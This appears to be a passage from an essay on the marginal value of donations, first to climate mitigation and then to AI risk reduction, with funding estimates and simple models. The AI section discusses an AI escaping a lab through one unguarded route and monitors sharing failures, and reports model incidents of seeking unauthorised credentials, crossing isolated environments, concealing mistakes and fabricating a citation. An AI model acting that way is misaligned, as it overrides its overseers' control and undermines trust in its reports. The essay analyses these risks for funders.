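A government that achieves half of a planned cut in carbon dioxide emissions still gets about half of the benefit, because each tonne avoided prevents about the same amount of warming. In the experiments modelled on climate negotiations, by contrast, players suffered one large loss if their contributions fell short of a threshold. The IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science, estimated in 2021 that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide raises the global temperature by about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. At the central rate, avoiding 1 billion tonnes prevents 0.00045°C of warming.

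The straight line is partly a coincidence. *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (2026) attributes it to an approximate balance between the heat that carbon dioxide traps and the heat that the ocean takes up. Each further tonne traps slightly less heat than the one before, but the ocean also becomes less effective at slowing the warming. The balance may fail at high temperatures. According to *A stable hothouse triggered by a tipping mechanism* (2026), very high emissions could cause more warming than the line predicts. The line also applies only to carbon dioxide. Methane breaks down much faster, so the effect of a methane cut depends more on its timing.

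Researchers use the line to calculate a *carbon budget*, the amount of carbon dioxide people can still emit before warming reaches a given level. In *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026) start from average human-caused warming of 1.24°C over 2016–2025 and allow 0.10°C for future warming from other pollutants, which leaves 0.16°C before 1.5°C. At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, that permits about 360 billion tonnes of emissions from the middle of that decade. People had emitted most of this by the start of 2026, leaving about 130 billion tonnes for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. That is a little over three years of emissions at the present rate.

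The first tonne of CO2 emitted after a carbon budget runs out does no more harm than the tonne before it. *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (Friedlingstein et al., 2026) puts the remaining budgets at 170 billion tonnes for 1.5°C, 525 billion for 1.7°C and 1,055 billion for 2°C. Each extra tenth of a degree therefore allows about another 177 billion tonnes, both from 1.5°C to 1.7°C and from 1.7°C to 2°C. The two teams' figures for 1.5°C differ by 40 billion tonnes, which is large relative to the remaining budget but corresponds to only about 0.02°C of warming.

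### Damages that grow faster than the temperature

Each additional degree of warming does more harm than the last. In DICE, a widely used model of the climate and the economy, damage rises with the square of the temperature increase. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* describes the 2023 version, in which 3°C of warming costs the world about 3.1% of its output each year. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) breaks that figure down into three parts: 1.62% from a review of published estimates, 1% for tipping points, and 0.5%, chosen by judgement, for effects the other two leave out.

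With T for warming in degrees, the loss as a percentage of output is 3.12 × (T/3)², and its slope is about 0.69 × T. In a world economy of $100 trillion, this gives:

| Warming | Annual loss | Annual loss avoided by emitting 1 billion tonnes less |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 0.8% | $470 million |
| 2°C | 1.4% | $620 million |
| 3°C | 3.1% | $940 million |
| 4°C | 5.5% | $1,250 million |

Mitigation has diminishing returns because each additional degree of warming does more damage than the last. The first cuts avoid the highest temperatures, where each tonne does the most harm, and later cuts prevent less. But the returns fall slowly. Avoiding a tonne is worth half as much at 1.5°C as at 3°C, and it takes about 3,300 billion tonnes to warm the world from one to the other, nearly 80 years of emissions at the present rate. No donor, and hardly any government, could cut enough to noticeably change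 the value of cutting another tonne.

Economists disagree much more about how large the damage is. *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus* uses two estimates of the damage from 3°C of warming, 2.1% and 6.7% of world output. Choosing the higher one makes preventing each tonne about three times as valuable, but the shape of the curve stays the same because damage rises with the square of warming in both. Estimates of the *social cost of carbon*, the value of the total harm from emitting one more tonne, vary even more widely. Harvard Gazette (2024) reports that the economists Bilal and Känzig put it at $1,056, compared with $185 in another recent estimate. Bilal and Känzig studied changes in global temperature, while the lower estimate relies on local temperatures. A donor who could prevent a tonne for $10 would produce benefits worth about 18 times the donation on the lower estimate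 and about 106 times on the higher one.

### Tipping points at unknown temperatures

A *tipping point* is a level of warming, or of some other stress, beyond which part of the climate system changes greatly and often irreversibly. For example, an ice sheet may start melting and continue even if the temperature stops rising. If this were certain to happen at exactly 2°C, the harm would jump at that temperature, and emissions cuts that lowered peak warming from 2.61°C to 2.60°C would not prevent it.

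Nobody knows exactly what temperature would trigger a tipping point, so the expected damage rises gradually with warming, just as the expected benefit of funding rises gradually when a problem's cost is unknown. Suppose that crossing a tipping point would do $20 trillion of damage, and that it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1.5°C and 3.5°C. Each degree of warming within that range then adds 50 percentage points to the chance of crossing it. Avoiding a billion tonnes of emissions lowers the peak temperature by 0.00045°C and the chance of crossing by 0.0225 percentage points, which is worth $4.5 billion, or $4.50 per tonne. If scientists narrowed the range to between 1.9°C and 2.1°C, avoiding a tonne would be worth $45 if warming was going to peak inside that range, but nothing, as far as this tipping point is concerned, if it was going to peak at 2.6°C.

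Lemoine and Traeger (2012), in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, build this idea into a model of the whole economy. Their policymaker knows that a threshold may exist but not where it is. Emitting more raises the chance of crossing the threshold in the next period. It also leaves the world hotter if the crossing happens anyway, when further warming may do more harm. A model without tipping points leaves out both effects. In their main simulations, including them raises the best near-term carbon tax by up to 45% and lowers peak warming by up to 0.5°C. The tax increase is substantial but much smaller than the gap between $185 and $1,056.

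The value of a tonne depends only on how much it changes the risk. In a related model, de Zeeuw and van der Ploeg, in *Climate Tipping and Economic Growth*, find that the part of the carbon tax meant to reduce the risk should be proportional to the *marginal* hazard of a catastrophe, which is how much warming raises its probability. If a catastrophe were certain to happen, that would be a reason to save and prepare, but it would add nothing to this part of the tax.

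Economists often assume, as Wiskich (2019) does, that each further rise in temperature is equally likely to trigger tipping. In later work, Wiskich shows that if the risk rises linearly with temperature, the social cost of a tonne of emissions in a standard model doesn't depend on how hot the world is expected to become. Tipping points of this kind make avoiding each tonne more valuable without creating a threshold in the returns to mitigation.

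The assumption is crude for any single tipping point but reasonable for many together, because the temperatures at which they are likely to tip overlap. *Earth System Tipping Points and Risks* (Abrams, Armstrong McKay and colleagues, 2025) reports that present warming is already within the lower end of the uncertainty ranges for several of them. More could tip between 1.5°C and 2°C, and many more become likelier at the 2–3°C expected under current policies. Mongabay's *Five crucial earth systems near a tipping point* (2025) lists permafrost, the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets and a system of North Atlantic currents as likely to tip at around 1.5°C. Avoiding a tonne of emissions at any level of warming between 1.5°C and 3°C would therefore lower at least one of these risks.

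A policymaker in Lemoine and Traeger's model learns that every temperature the world has already reached is safe. Actual learning is slower, because an ice sheet can take centuries to respond and may have passed its threshold without anyone noticing. This delay also means the world may avoid the worst consequences of crossing a slow tipping point if it cools soon enough afterwards. Rapid warming may shut down the Atlantic circulation, which carries heat northwards, even if the temperature stays below the circulation's critical level, so avoiding a tonne of emissions now could be worth more than avoiding one in 2050.

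Warming has already passed the central estimate of the tipping point for warm-water coral reefs. The National Oceanography Centre's *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* puts that estimate at 1.2°C, with a range of 1°C to 1.5°C, and human-caused warming reached 1.37°C in 2025. If warming stabilised at 1.5°C, the reefs would have a more than 99% chance of tipping, and saving them on any large scale would require a return to about 1°C or below. At the IPCC's rate of warming per tonne, cooling the planet from 1.37°C to 1°C would require removing roughly 800 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air. Even at $100 per tonne, this would cost about $80 trillion, and Forster and colleagues caution that cooling may not closely mirror warming when removals are very large. Mitigation therefore has something like a minimum budget for large-scale reef recovery, though smaller sums can still protect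 fragments of reef from overfishing and pollution.

### Temperature thresholds and funding thresholds

Donations that reduce warming can do good even if total funding is too low to meet the 1.5°C target, because missing it by 0.1°C is less bad than missing it by 1°C. People who hear that the world must stay below 1.5°C may confuse a temperature threshold, a level of warming at which harm jumps, with a funding threshold, a total below which donations are wasted.

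Even a tipping point at a known temperature would rarely create a funding threshold. Donors would also need to know how much everyone else will emit and how strongly the climate will respond. If the world emits another 3,000 billion tonnes of CO2, the IPCC's likely range implies additional warming of 0.8°C to 1.9°C. The amount of mitigation needed to stay below 2°C would therefore be uncertain even if we knew exactly how the ice sheets respond to warming. And money that failed to prevent tipping would still reduce heatwaves, floods and crop losses.

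Official estimates of investment needs can be misread in a similar way. In *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026*, Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues (2026) put the need at at least $6.2 trillion a year by 2035, about three times present spending. They describe this as the lowest need across the scenarios they examined, not as a target. If annual investment reached only $4 trillion, the additional wind farms and electric buses would still cut emissions.

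Stopping warming altogether is close to all-or-nothing, because the temperature keeps rising until net carbon dioxide emissions reach zero. But a world that reaches zero later can still stabilise at a lower temperature than one that gets there sooner, if it emits less in total along the way.

### Projects that arrive in lumps

Individual climate projects have funding thresholds. A transmission line that stops 10 kilometres short of a wind farm carries no power from it. A company trying to make steel without coal must build a whole plant before it can show lenders that the process works at commercial scale. If the plant costs $1 billion and the company can raise only $800 million, it may build nothing.

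Buyers can create a similar threshold for technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Suppose a bank will lend for a removal plant once customers have promised to buy 500,000 tonnes. The plant won't be built if they promise to buy only 400,000, but another 100,000 would secure the loan. Unlike ordinary donors to a half-funded project, customers who pay only on delivery can spend their money elsewhere if the plant never opens, so their promise is close to the refundable pledge described earlier.

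Legislation is even lumpier, since a carbon tax that falls one vote short cuts no emissions. But a donation usually raises the chance of success, as it does in other political campaigns.

These lumps matter a great deal to the people funding them, but they have very little effect on how returns change with total world spending. A $2 billion transmission line costs about 0.1% of one year's climate investment. Thousands of projects are at different stages of completion, so another $10 billion spread across the field would finish some and start others. A foundation with $20 million can't build the line, but it might pay for the planning work that allows a utility to build it, or help the steel company find its missing lenders.

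### Solar power and learning curves

Solar power is the clearest case of increasing returns in climate mitigation. Abraham and colleagues cite figures showing that the cost of electricity from solar panels, averaged over a plant's lifetime, fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2024. Onshore wind fell by 70% and battery storage by 93%. Manufacturers tend to get better and cheaper at making a technology as they make more of it, and a *learning curve* describes the pattern. In its usual form, the price falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

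price after Q units = first price × Q^(−b)

If the price falls by 20% with each doubling, b is about 0.32. Total spending then grows more slowly than the number of units, because later units are cheaper. Doubling all the money ever spent on the technology buys about 2.8 times as many units. As with the water treatment plant, the average value of the spending rises with the total, but here it keeps rising for as long as learning continues.

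This doesn't yet show how much an early buyer contributed. Suppose later customers will buy a fixed number of panels whatever happens. One extra panel now moves each later purchase one place along the curve, so the later customers avoid paying today's price once and instead pay for one more panel at the end of the line. Their total saving is

price today − price at the end of the line

If cumulative production caused the whole 90% fall in solar costs, each dollar spent on solar in 2010 saved later buyers about 90 cents by 2024, in addition to the electricity it produced. That saving is large, but it can never exceed the original dollar. The 90-cent estimate is also probably too high, because research and cheaper materials also lowered costs, and lower prices led to more production as well as resulting from it.

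Solar subsidies also helped lower the price of panels, which led people to buy more of them, and sooner. Once solar undercut new fossil-fuel plants in many markets, investors began to build it for profit. Subsidies that brought that point forward by even a few months may have prevented far more emissions this way than through the panels they paid for. An evaluator in 2010 who counted only the tonnes avoided by each subsidised panel would have missed this effect.

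Another dollar for ordinary solar farms achieves much less today. The National Oceanography Centre reports that growth in solar and wind is already self-sustaining worldwide. If solar costs fall by another 20% over the next decade, the learning bonus for later buyers is at most 20 cents per dollar. If investors would have installed nine in ten of the subsidised panels anyway, only a tenth of the spending is additional, so the maximum bonus falls to 2 cents and the direct emissions savings fall by 90%.

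Cheap panels also don't guarantee that people will install them. Abraham and colleagues report that renewable energy investment fell by 9.5% in 2025, mainly because of a drop in China amid uncertainty over new electricity pricing rules. Solar was still the cheapest source of power that year. Money for grids, storage or better market rules may therefore add more solar capacity than further panel subsidies. The case for subsidies is stronger in the poorest countries, many of which depend on grants and cheap public loans because private finance is scarce.

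Technologies at an earlier stage, such as the green steel, hydrogen and ammonia that the National Oceanography Centre mentions, could offer learning benefits like those of solar in 2010. But solar is an unusually favourable example, since factories can make millions of identical panels and improve the process each month. A donor who backs a young technology because solar succeeded should allow for the chance that the new technology's costs will barely fall.

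### How much the world spends

According to Climate Policy Initiative's latest totals, released in June 2026, climate finance was roughly $2 trillion in 2024. Of that, $1.9 trillion went to mitigation and $64 billion to adaptation, with the rest serving both. A preliminary estimate for 2025 is $2.06 trillion. Growth slowed from 30% in 2021 to 6% in 2024 and about 2.5% in 2025. Part of the slowdown may reflect falling prices, since a country that pays less for each solar panel can install more with the same money.

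Philanthropy provides less than 1% of total mitigation funding. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) estimates that foundations and individuals gave between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion to climate mitigation in 2024, about 2.1% of all charitable giving. Menon and Dooley (2026), in *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020*, report that foundations provided $6 billion of this, 30% more than in 2023. Early signs suggest giving held steady or rose in 2025.

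The $2 trillion is a poor guide to what a well-chosen gift would achieve, because most of it is investment that people expect to earn back. Households spent about $330 billion on things such as electric cars, heat pumps and rooftop solar. Only $134 billion of the total came as grants. Household spending on electric cars does little to reduce a donor's opportunities to fund research on cement.

Mitigation finance is also very unevenly spread, with nearly 95% going to energy, transport and buildings. Industry received $29 billion of all climate finance in 2024 and waste received $10 billion, although Abraham and colleagues think both have high potential for cutting emissions. They recommend that public funders leave mature technologies to private investors and move into sectors where commercial money is still scarce. More than 70% of the foundation funding that targets one country or region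 goes to the United States and Europe. Menon attributes this partly to a shortage of known grantees elsewhere and to doubts about how much money they could absorb. Low funding in other regions may therefore reflect start-up costs that a first funder would have to pay.

Donors can also use money in ways that investors can't. Suppose a $1 million campaign raises the chance of a clean-energy law by one percentage point, and the law would prevent 200 million tonnes of emissions. The expected saving is 2 million tonnes, at 50 cents a tonne. The trillions that companies spend on solar farms are almost no evidence of whether that estimate is right. The amount that other donors already spend on similar campaigns is more informative. Climate philanthropy now exceeds $10 billion a year, so a competent campaign can no longer be assumed to be the only one of its kind.

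### Estimates for the next dollar

*Longterm cost-effectiveness of Founders Pledge's Climate Change Fund*, an EA Forum post from 2022, collects several estimates of how much carbon dioxide a dollar prevents. Founders Pledge is a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, and its climate fund makes grants to groups such as the Clean Air Task Force, an American advocacy organisation. The post also cites an estimate by Bressler that each additional 4,400 tonnes emitted in 2020 would cause one heat-related death by 2100. Combining the two gives a rough cost per life saved:

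| Use of money | Cost per tonne | Implied cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panel subsidies | $500 | $2.2 million |
| Wind subsidies | $25 | $110,000 |
| Reforestation | $3 | $15,000 |
| Founders Pledge's approximate minimum standard | $1 | $4,400 |
| Clean Air Task Force projects (optimistic) | 3 cents | $140 |

The first three rows come from a 2018 review. They are out of date for solar, and they omit any effect of subsidies on later prices. The last row depends on judgements about how much one organisation can influence policy. Johannes Ackva, who leads the climate team at Founders Pledge, thought the original analysis "radically underestimated the real uncertainty in both directions".

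The post mainly estimates how much the climate fund reduces *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. It puts the existential risk from climate change at 0.01%, or one basis point, which is the geometric mean of guesses by the philosopher Toby Ord (0.1%) and the researcher John Halstead (0.001%). Dividing this risk by expected greenhouse gas emissions of about 3,760 billion tonnes between 2020 and 2100 gives roughly 0.27 basis points per 1,000 billion tonnes. This is an average. If the risk grows faster than the temperature, the last tonnes add more risk than the average tonne, so preventing them is worth more.

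The post relies on Ackva's informed guess that there is a 95% chance the cost of preventing a tonne is between a hundredth of a cent and $10. The resulting estimate for $1 billion given to the fund has a mean of 0.64 basis points and a median of about 0.006. The mean is about a hundred times the median because it depends on the small chance that grants prevent emissions at extremely low cost. Raising the low end of the range from a hundredth to a tenth of a cent would cut the mean by a factor of about 15.

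The mean describes, at most, a small gift made before the best opportunities run out, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of $1 billion. It implies that each dollar averts 2,340 tonnes of emissions, and at that rate $1.6 billion would eliminate all the emissions expected by 2100. The post acknowledges that the figure appears too high and compares it with the Clean Air Task Force estimate, which is about 70 times lower.

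Six people or organisations had said how much risk reduction they would require from $1 billion. Their median answer was 2.17 basis points, about three times the fund's mean. The post concludes that climate projects are probably not among the most cost-effective ways to reduce existential risk. But the answers ranged from 0.05 to 10 basis points. Coefficient Giving gave the lowest and described it as conservative. A commenter argued that it was also the most relevant, because it referred to the last dollar a funder would spend, while the others referred to current opportunities. The fund's mean is well above that threshold, but its median is below it. A simpler calculation in a later comment gives 0.025 basis points per $1 billion, half the lowest threshold.

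Founders Pledge largely agreed with the conclusion. Ackva replied that climate work is not the best way to reduce existential risk at the margin, and that when people ask where to put more money or staff, he usually steers them away from climate and towards other long-term priorities. Matt Lerner, the organisation's research director, added that many of its 1,700 members want to give to climate regardless, and that the fund moves their money to much better climate projects than they would otherwise support. Lerner still thinks the grants are a comparatively cost-effective way to improve the long-term future, though not the best one.

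## What more money buys in AI risk mitigation

A climate project prevents about the same amount of warming with each tonne of carbon dioxide it avoids, but work on AI risk has no comparable unit of progress. A grant might pay for a test that exposes a dangerous flaw, a meeting about a treaty or a theory that proves useless. To estimate what the next grant will achieve, a donor has to judge whether reducing AI risk is one problem that takes a minimum budget to solve or many problems on which partial progress helps.

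People who think reducing AI risk requires a minimum budget are usually thinking of *alignment*, the task of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. People who expect partial gains often include other dangers too, such as biological weapons designed with AI, stolen models and a small group using AI to seize power.

### Safeguards that must all hold

A safeguard with one flaw may be worth almost nothing against a capable opponent. Suppose a laboratory runs an AI system that is far more capable than its staff and would escape their control if it could. If there are ten ways out of its computers, closing nine gains little when the system can find the tenth. If each way out has a safeguard that independently has a 50% chance of holding, the chance that all ten hold is 0.1%. Improving each safeguard to 60% raises that chance to only 0.6%, but improving each from 90% to 100%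 raises it from 35% to 100%, so most of the benefit comes from the last improvements.

There may also be no second attempt. Engineers made aircraft safer by studying crashes, but nobody could study a catastrophe that killed everyone.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, uses the term *logistic success curve* for a related idea. On this curve, good work improves the odds of success by some factor, but the effect on the probability depends on where the odds started. Suppose every $1 billion of work doubles the odds:

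| Odds of success | Chance of success | Chance after another $1bn | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1 to 10 | 9.1% | 16.7% | 7.6 |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 10 to 1 | 90.9% | 95.2% | 4.3 |

Yudkowsky thinks humanity's chance of success is very low. If it were 0.1% and each additional $1 billion doubled the odds, $10 billion would raise it to about 51%. That is an average of 5 percentage points per billion, although the first billion would add only 0.1. He has suggested judging work by how much it improves the logarithm of the odds, which gives every doubling equal credit. But an early doubling is worth little to a donor unless other people are likely to pay for the later ones.

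The table assumes that equal sums of money multiply the odds by equal amounts. If instead the odds double only when total spending doubles, and $100 billion would make them even, the chance of success after x billion dollars is x/(x + 100). The first billion adds about 1 percentage point and the eleventh about 0.8, so returns diminish from the start. The curve is also logistic when plotted against the logarithm of spending. Someone can therefore agree with Yudkowsky that the odds are poor without concluding that small contributions hardly matter.

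### Risks that money can reduce a little at a time

Returns are different when any one of several safeguards is enough. If a monitoring program catches half of an AI system's dangerous actions, a second, equally effective monitor cuts the share that gets through from 50% to 25%, and a third cuts it to 12.5%. The first monitor is useful on its own, and each one after it adds less. These figures assume that the monitors fail independently, but a trick that gets past one may get past all three.

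Recent failures fit both views. According to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*, OpenAI disclosed six incidents of unexpected or worrying behaviour by its models in September 2026. They included seeking unauthorised credentials and communicating between environments that OpenAI had meant to isolate. None ended in catastrophe, and the company could learn from them, as the partial-gains view would predict. But someone who believes in a threshold would also expect weaker systems to fail in survivable ways. Failures in much more capable systems would help distinguish the two views, but that evidence may come too late.

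Much of the field's work is useful on either view. The GTR AI Safety Fund, which the German investor Jan Beckers launched in September 2026, covers cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, and international agreements, as well as loss of control. Better outbreak detection would save lives whether a virus came from an AI-assisted attack or from nature. A testing standard can prevent some accidents even if only half the industry follows it.

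Donors can also fund efforts to delay dangerous AI systems. Suppose the world spends $2 billion a year on AI safety work, and a $10 million campaign has a 1% chance of delaying those systems by one year. On average, the campaign adds $20 million of safety work before they arrive, twice what the same money would add directly. A delay also gives new researchers time to gain experience. It helps less if safety work slows down too, or if less careful developers use the time to catch up.

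### Easy, intermediate and near-impossible alignment

In 2023, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, described a range of scenarios for how hard it might be to align advanced AI. In the optimistic scenario, existing methods are largely enough. In the intermediate one, alignment takes a major scientific and engineering effort but is achievable. In the pessimistic one, nobody can reliably control a system much more capable than people, so the world should not build one.

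We can treat these scenarios as a probability distribution over D, the total spending needed to solve alignment. Suppose the world will have spent $10 billion on alignment by the time the first dangerous system arrives, and consider the effect of another $1 billion:

| Scenario | Cost of solving alignment | Chance of success at $10bn | Chance of success at $11bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Less than $1bn | 100% | 100% |
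| Intermediate | $1bn to $100bn, log-uniform | 50% | 52.1% |
| Near-impossible | More than anyone will spend | 0% | 0% |

If the intermediate scenario has a 40% probability, the extra billion raises the overall chance of success by about 0.8 percentage points. All of that gain comes from this scenario, because the expected marginal value, V·f(x), depends on how likely the funding threshold is to be close to the total the world will spend.

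An optimist might give the easy, intermediate and near-impossible scenarios probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and a pessimist might give them 10%, 40% and 50%. If the intermediate scenario carries a 50% chance of success, the optimist expects a 70% chance of success overall and the pessimist 30%. They still agree exactly on the value of the next billion, because that depends on the probability of the intermediate scenario and the likely costs within it. Someone certain of either extreme would have no reason to fund more research on solving alignment.

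Funders might still support other work. If alignment is easy, laboratories still have to use the methods that work, and other dangers remain. If it is nearly impossible, money can help show that current methods fail and build support for not developing the most dangerous systems. Anthropic said this would become its own aim in the pessimistic scenario. The table leaves out the costs of these efforts and their chances of success.

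Alignment also differs from the drug in the earlier examples because researchers may not know when they have solved it. A method that works on today's models can fail on more capable ones. A funder who plans to spend in stages will therefore have weaker evidence about when to stop than one paying for drug trials.

### How much the field spends

Philanthropic spending is growing quickly. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, updated in November 2026, lists 13 funders whose expected donations for the year total about $1.85 billion, compared with about $570 million in 2025. If returns were logarithmic in annual spending, this growth alone would cut the value of the next dollar by more than two-thirds.

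Over half of the 2026 total comes from one funder, Coefficient Giving. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion expected in 2026. These figures cover technical AI safety, security and efforts to bring more people and organisations into the field. They count money promised, some of which will take years to spend. For example, a grant to Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, provides more than $70 million over two years. The bulletin's higher figure for Coefficient Giving in 2025, $409 million, includes a fund that also covers other catastrophic risks.

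The second-largest figure, $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, is much less certain. The foundation is a charity that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that it planned to invest at least $1 billion during the year, but that total includes medical research and community programmes. In June the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which covers biosecurity and young people's use of AI as well as model safety. It had not published a list of those grants by November.

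Governments and companies report their efforts in ways that are hard to add to these totals:

| Source of support | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 13 philanthropic funders | About $1.85bn expected in 2026 | Plans and estimates, with some money counted twice |
| UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project | More than £27m | A pool that includes money from companies and philanthropists |
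| AI Forge, a US government programme | About $1.5m per award | One-year awards for university-led research |
| Nvidia | $250m over five years | The stated value of computing power for British research, not cash |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI | 373 safety staff | An outside estimate, out of more than 11,000 employees |
| Anthropic | 6% to 12% of computing power | Safety monitoring, with the share depending on the task |

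The two government entries are single programmes, so total public spending is higher. The staff count comes from the research firm Glass.ai, which searched online profiles and other public sources. The count includes people working on security and on users' mental health, as well as temporary fellows. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimate too low but declined to give their own numbers. If each of the 373 people cost $1 million a year, which is only a guess, the total would be $373 million a year, excluding computing power.

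Much less is spent on AI safety than on AI as a whole. Manifund (2025), a platform for funding AI safety projects, put the ratio at between 1 to 100 and 1 to 1,000. That is a reason to look for neglected work, but the ratio doesn't measure what another dollar for safety would achieve. Most spending on AI pays for products and data centres, and a company that doubles its data centres lowers the ratio without making safety research any cheaper.

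### People, access and agreement

Money can buy computing power within weeks, but experienced researchers and managers take longer to find or train. Coefficient Giving describes staff time as the main limit on its impact and sees more promising projects than people to work on them. It has sped up its decisions, in one case taking 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Faster grants remove one delay, but the institute still has to recruit people who understand the subject.

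When people are scarce, a grant can raise pay more than it raises output. Suppose an organisation has 100 researchers and can attract 10 more only by raising everyone's salary from $200,000 to $300,000. The recruits cost $3 million a year and the raises cost another $10 million, so each additional researcher costs $1.3 million a year. Dividing the new payroll by the number of researchers would give a cost of only $300,000.

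Some inputs depend on decisions that donors can't make. Outside researchers need access to unreleased models to test them properly, and only the companies can grant it. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators with access like that of employees, common safety standards and international coordination on the pace of progress. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same kind of access, and that the heads of xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay. A dollar spent on outside testing will achieve more than before if the companies keep these promises, but otherwise a larger budget may only pay for more tests of models that are already public.

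Political agreement is harder still. In an interview with Gilson (2026), the economist Charles Jones compares the race between laboratories to a prisoner's dilemma. Each laboratory may think that it should stay in the race because slowing down alone would change little and because it is safer than its rivals. Donors can pay for negotiations and for research on how to verify an agreement, but they can't guarantee that governments will sign one.

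These limits matter more if AI that transforms society is coming soon. The head of Coefficient Giving's AI work thinks it could arrive within the next few years, and Anthropic's timeline puts AI systems that improve their successors in early 2027. If either forecast is right, money that arrives in 2029 may be too late.

Much more money may be coming. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, estimates it at $40 billion a year and links it to two stock-market listings. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Not all of this will go to AI safety. So far, most of the big funders other than the OpenAI Foundation have been in the field for a long time, according to the July edition of the *ai safety funder bulletin*.

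If returns are logarithmic and future donations make the final total ten times larger, an ordinary dollar of research today is worth a tenth as much. But a dollar that prepares the field to use the later money can be worth more. If a $10 million training programme makes a later $10 billion 1% more effective, it does as much good as adding $100 million later. Coefficient Giving similarly argues for spending quickly because organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use large sums well.

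### AI systems as safety researchers

AI could make people less of a bottleneck by doing some of the research itself. According to Hindustan Times, the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November 2026. If that report is correct, a new tool made the proof possible without a large increase in the number of mathematicians. If AI labour lowers the cost of solving alignment in the same way, a funding threshold that looks out of reach with human researchers alone may become affordable.

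Laboratories already use AI for much of their own research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its research and development, up from almost none in February. Anthropic counted Claude as leading when it took a task from a general instruction to a finished result while a person mainly reviewed the work.

Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, but a safety method that passes every test may still fail in a new situation. OpenAI has disclosed incidents in which models concealed mistakes, and one in which a model fabricated a citation. Such errors are particularly damaging in safety research because people relying on the results may not notice them. Anthropic has warned that models that speed up their own development could become harder to understand or control.

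The need for human checking limits the savings. Suppose solving alignment would cost $50 billion at human prices, and people must do $10 billion of that work themselves. If AI makes the other $40 billion of work 100 times cheaper, the total falls only to $10.4 billion, about a fifth of the original cost. Beyond this point, money spent on better ways to check AI research would do more than money spent on making the research cheaper.

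AI labour also shortens the time left for safety research, because laboratories use it to build more capable models. If it makes safety research four times cheaper but cuts the time left from eight years to two, a constant annual budget buys no more safety work in total. Donors should therefore be cautious about waiting for cheaper research, even if they are confident the price will fall.

### Jones's estimate of the right total

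*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the methods governments use for road safety and pollution to the question of how much society as a whole should spend. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person, about $85,000. Jones compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and gave up nearly 4% of GDP.

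The $100,000 is what it would be worth to remove the whole risk. To find the best amount to spend, Jones also has to assume how well spending works. If a country spends G years' worth of GDP in total, the remaining risk in the model is

δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ(1 − ξ)^G]

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that money could ever remove, and ξ is the fraction of that share removed by spending the first year's GDP. In the baseline case, δ₀ is 1% and φ and ξ are both one half. Spending a year's GDP therefore lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625%. Jones assumes the values of φ and ξ and tests a wide range of them.

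In Jones's baseline, if the danger is ten years away, the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP every year on reducing AI risk, which would leave a risk of 0.67%. The figure is 16.9% if the danger is five years away and 10.2% if it is twenty. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the average is 8.1%. The best amount is at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in a third of them, where the risk is very low or spending does little. One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year. These results give no weight to future generations.

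However, the baseline result fails a simple check. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. It would reduce each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model appears to compare the value of a life with one year's income, even though the spending lasts ten years. With this corrected, the first dollar returns about 41 cents, and the best amount to spend in the baseline case is zero. The simulations use the same equation, so their average is also too high.

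Jones's broader conclusion can still hold after the correction, but only if the risk is higher or the spending is more effective. In the corrected model, optimal spending is zero unless the risk is above about 2.4%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, optimal spending in the corrected model is about 8% of GDP a year.

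The effectiveness assumption may also greatly understate what the first few billion dollars would achieve. In the baseline case, the United States would have to spend roughly $900 billion to lower the risk by the first basis point (0.01%). If some early projects can lower it much more cheaply, they are worth funding even at a 1% risk. But the model can't show whether AI risk has a funding threshold, because its formula assumes that returns diminish from the first dollar.

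### From the best total to the next dollar

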